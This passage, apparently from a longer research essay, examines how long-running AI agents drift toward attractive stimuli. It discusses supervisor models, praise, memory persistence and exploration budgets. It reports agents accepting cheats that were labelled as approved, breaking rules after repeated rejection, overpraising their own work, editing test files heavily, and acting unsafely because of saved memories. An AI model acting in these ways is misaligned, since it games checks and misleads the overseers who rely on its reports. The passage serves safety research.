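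A stronger measure is to have a second model watch the first. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues reported training such a supervisor. They call it a steering agent, although it doesn't alter the other model's activations. Each time the record grows, the supervisor reads it along with the goal and quickly decides whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes an intervention only if it decides to intervene.

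To train the supervisor, the researchers went back to moments in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the agent's results with and without them. The supervisor learned which interventions improved the answer and when intervening made the most difference. The agent's own weights stayed fixed.

On seven sets of search questions, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 42.70 alone and 49.36 with a trained supervisor, which intervened an average of 0.93 times per task. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Before training, the supervisor added 1.84 points. After training, it added 17.11 at its highest frequency of intervention. It also raised the scores of three agents it had never trained with by 5.92 to 15.78 points.

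The supervisor ran on a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. But when Shen and colleagues trained the same model to plan ahead, it added only about three points, and when they trained it to check finished answers, it added about two. This suggests that stepping in during the task matters.

An untrained supervisor lowered the score of a five-agent team by 1.04 points, and by 7.14 points when it had to intervene every time one agent handed work to another. Turns per task also rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points when it intervened at every handoff.

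The single agent's tasks took about six turns each, much shorter than a run of several days, and the drift was mostly redundant searching. It is unknown whether a supervisor would notice a slow rise in visits to a pleasant site. The supervisor would probably need to see the number of visits so far as well as the latest steps, because each visit can look harmless by itself.

### Scores, praise and the model's interests

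Bare scores had little influence in the experiments by Kwon's group, but a label showing that the system had accepted a cheat strongly influenced Vaid's agents. Operators should therefore be more careful with messages that look like approval of an action than with stray numbers.

Some of the approval comes from the agent itself. Anthropic's developer found that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that a separate evaluator is easier to make sceptical. For web design, the evaluator sent the agent scores and a written critique over 5 to 15 rounds. The evaluator's ratings rose and then levelled off, though the developer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last. The agent also used the trend in its scores to decide whether to refine a design or start again, so hiding the scores would have removed useful information. In a test where the task was to build a game maker,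 the full harness, which also included a planner, cost over 20 times as much as a single agent.

Praise from users is a more plausible stimulus. The Center for AI Safety reports that thanks and kindness raise its measures of model wellbeing, and that berating the model lowers them. An agent that gets warm thanks for every progress report might start sending more reports. A plain acknowledgement is an easy way to avoid this. But filtering out praise while leaving in criticism would be a mistake, because Jhaveri and colleagues found that repeated rejection alone made Gemma 3 27B break rules more often.

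Measures of welfare-like states seem too uncertain to justify making an agent less reliable to raise its scores, though some people would object that withholding thanks is unkind to the model. The measures are still a reason not to subject it to pointless abuse, since avoiding that has no downside. Jhaveri and colleagues would manage welfare-like states for the sake of safety, provided that several measures agree and the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. Williams is more doubtful that the existing evidence points to such states.

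The Center for AI Safety presents euphorics as a practical way to make AIs happier. Anyone giving them to a working agent should do so at fixed times, regardless of what the agent has just done, because giving them in response to a particular action could reinforce that action.

### Optional inputs and people who might exploit them

The simplest protection is to leave out inputs the task doesn't need. An agent that reconciles invoices doesn't need a web browser. A research agent needs web access, but its search tool could return only the text relevant to a query, without images, feeds or links to other stories. The agent will then miss useful information that nobody expected it to need. No published study appears to have measured how such limits affect stimulus-seeking, so an operator has to weigh a known loss of information against an uncertain benefit.

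Limits also protect against people who would profit from an agent's preferences, such as a site owner who earns money from visits or a seller who wants an agent to choose a product. Euphorics are a poor way to exploit those preferences because they hardly transfer between models, so a site visited by many kinds of agents could affect only a few of them. The published method for images also uses the target model's weights, which outsiders can't get for a closed model.

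Ordinary flattery doesn't require such tailoring, though its effect is probably much weaker. An operator can guard against both by turning off image input where the task allows it, saving page content as well as addresses, and checking whether a rise in visits benefits someone outside the task.

### A budget for exploration

An agent in a long session tends to explore less, even before its context is full. On programming tasks, the agents in Froger and colleagues' study inspected 24–32% fewer files than in fresh sessions and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy, because they could reuse what they had learned about the code. But DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad changes too early and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

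Reuse can also hide mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and it kept using the script in later tasks. Across the three models, runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but rechecking an old script takes little work.

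In a 2,000-step run, an operator might reserve 100 steps for exploration, spread over the run with some at each change of task phase. The agent would use them to test neglected tools and recheck old assumptions, and would state which question about the task each step should answer. Otherwise, it could use the steps to visit entertaining pages. Giving the agent a bonus for anything new would be worse, because it could recreate the noisy-television problem.

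Resets don't reliably provide this exploration. In the two tasks after each summary, DeepSeek's output rose from 29% to 46% of its level in fresh sessions, but it didn't solve more tasks.

### Memory that outlives the session

A habit that exists only in the context ends with the session, unless the agent writes something down. Suppose an agent visits an entertaining site many times and saves a note that the site is a good source. The next session begins with that note, so the agent visits the site sooner, perhaps finds something useful there by chance, and saves a stronger recommendation. The tendency now persists across resets through the notes, even though the agent's weights haven't changed.

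Many memory systems would encourage this because they keep whatever seemed to work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests agents that save highly rated interactions and retrieve them for similar tasks later. *TAME* (2026) warns that selecting memories by task success can favour shortcuts that score well but are unreliable or unsafe. In one experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), several models behaved unsafely with such a memory but never without it, and in one scenario the change was abrupt. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, "procedural drift", in which an agent saves a clumsy workaround and keeps using it.

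Saved preferences can also affect unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories about a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task, such as merging a product catalogue. When the memories suggested a trait such as impatience or thrift, the models changed 38–83% of the critical tool settings for the worse, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral. For example, they chose a quick check over a thorough one.

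These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they paired the memories with different tasks, so that the wording no longer matched, GPT-5.4 showed 41% of the original effect and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 85%. Memory software often made the drift worse by dropping the personal context and storing the preference as a general instruction. For example, a note that an agent enjoyed a site while waiting for a download could become advice to check the site.

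These preferences belonged to the user, and no published study appears to have tested whether an agent's own attraction to a stimulus can carry over between sessions through its memory. The amount carried over in the notes could matter a lot, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose every session adds 8 percentage points to the agent's contact rate, and the notes carry half of any excess over the initial 2% into the next session. The contact rate rises from 2% to 10% in the first session, from 6% to 14% in the second and from 8% to 16% in the third. The starting rate eventually approaches 10%. If the notes carry only a tenth of the excess, the starting rate levels off at about 2.9%.

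Saving nothing would prevent this, but the agent would have to relearn everything in each session. Having it constantly rewrite its lessons is also risky. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that agents do better when they keep records of individual episodes than when they must merge them into general lessons. But an agent may copy the behavior it sees in raw records. A reasonable compromise is to archive the raw records outside the context and load only short factual notes, each with its source, the task it came from and an expiry date. A person or a separate model should approve any note that recommends a site or tool.

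Before relying on the notes, the operator can start the next session twice, once with them and once without, and compare how often the agent visits the site in the first few hundred steps. If the agent visits more often with the notes across several pairs of runs, that would mean the notes are carrying the tendency into the new session.
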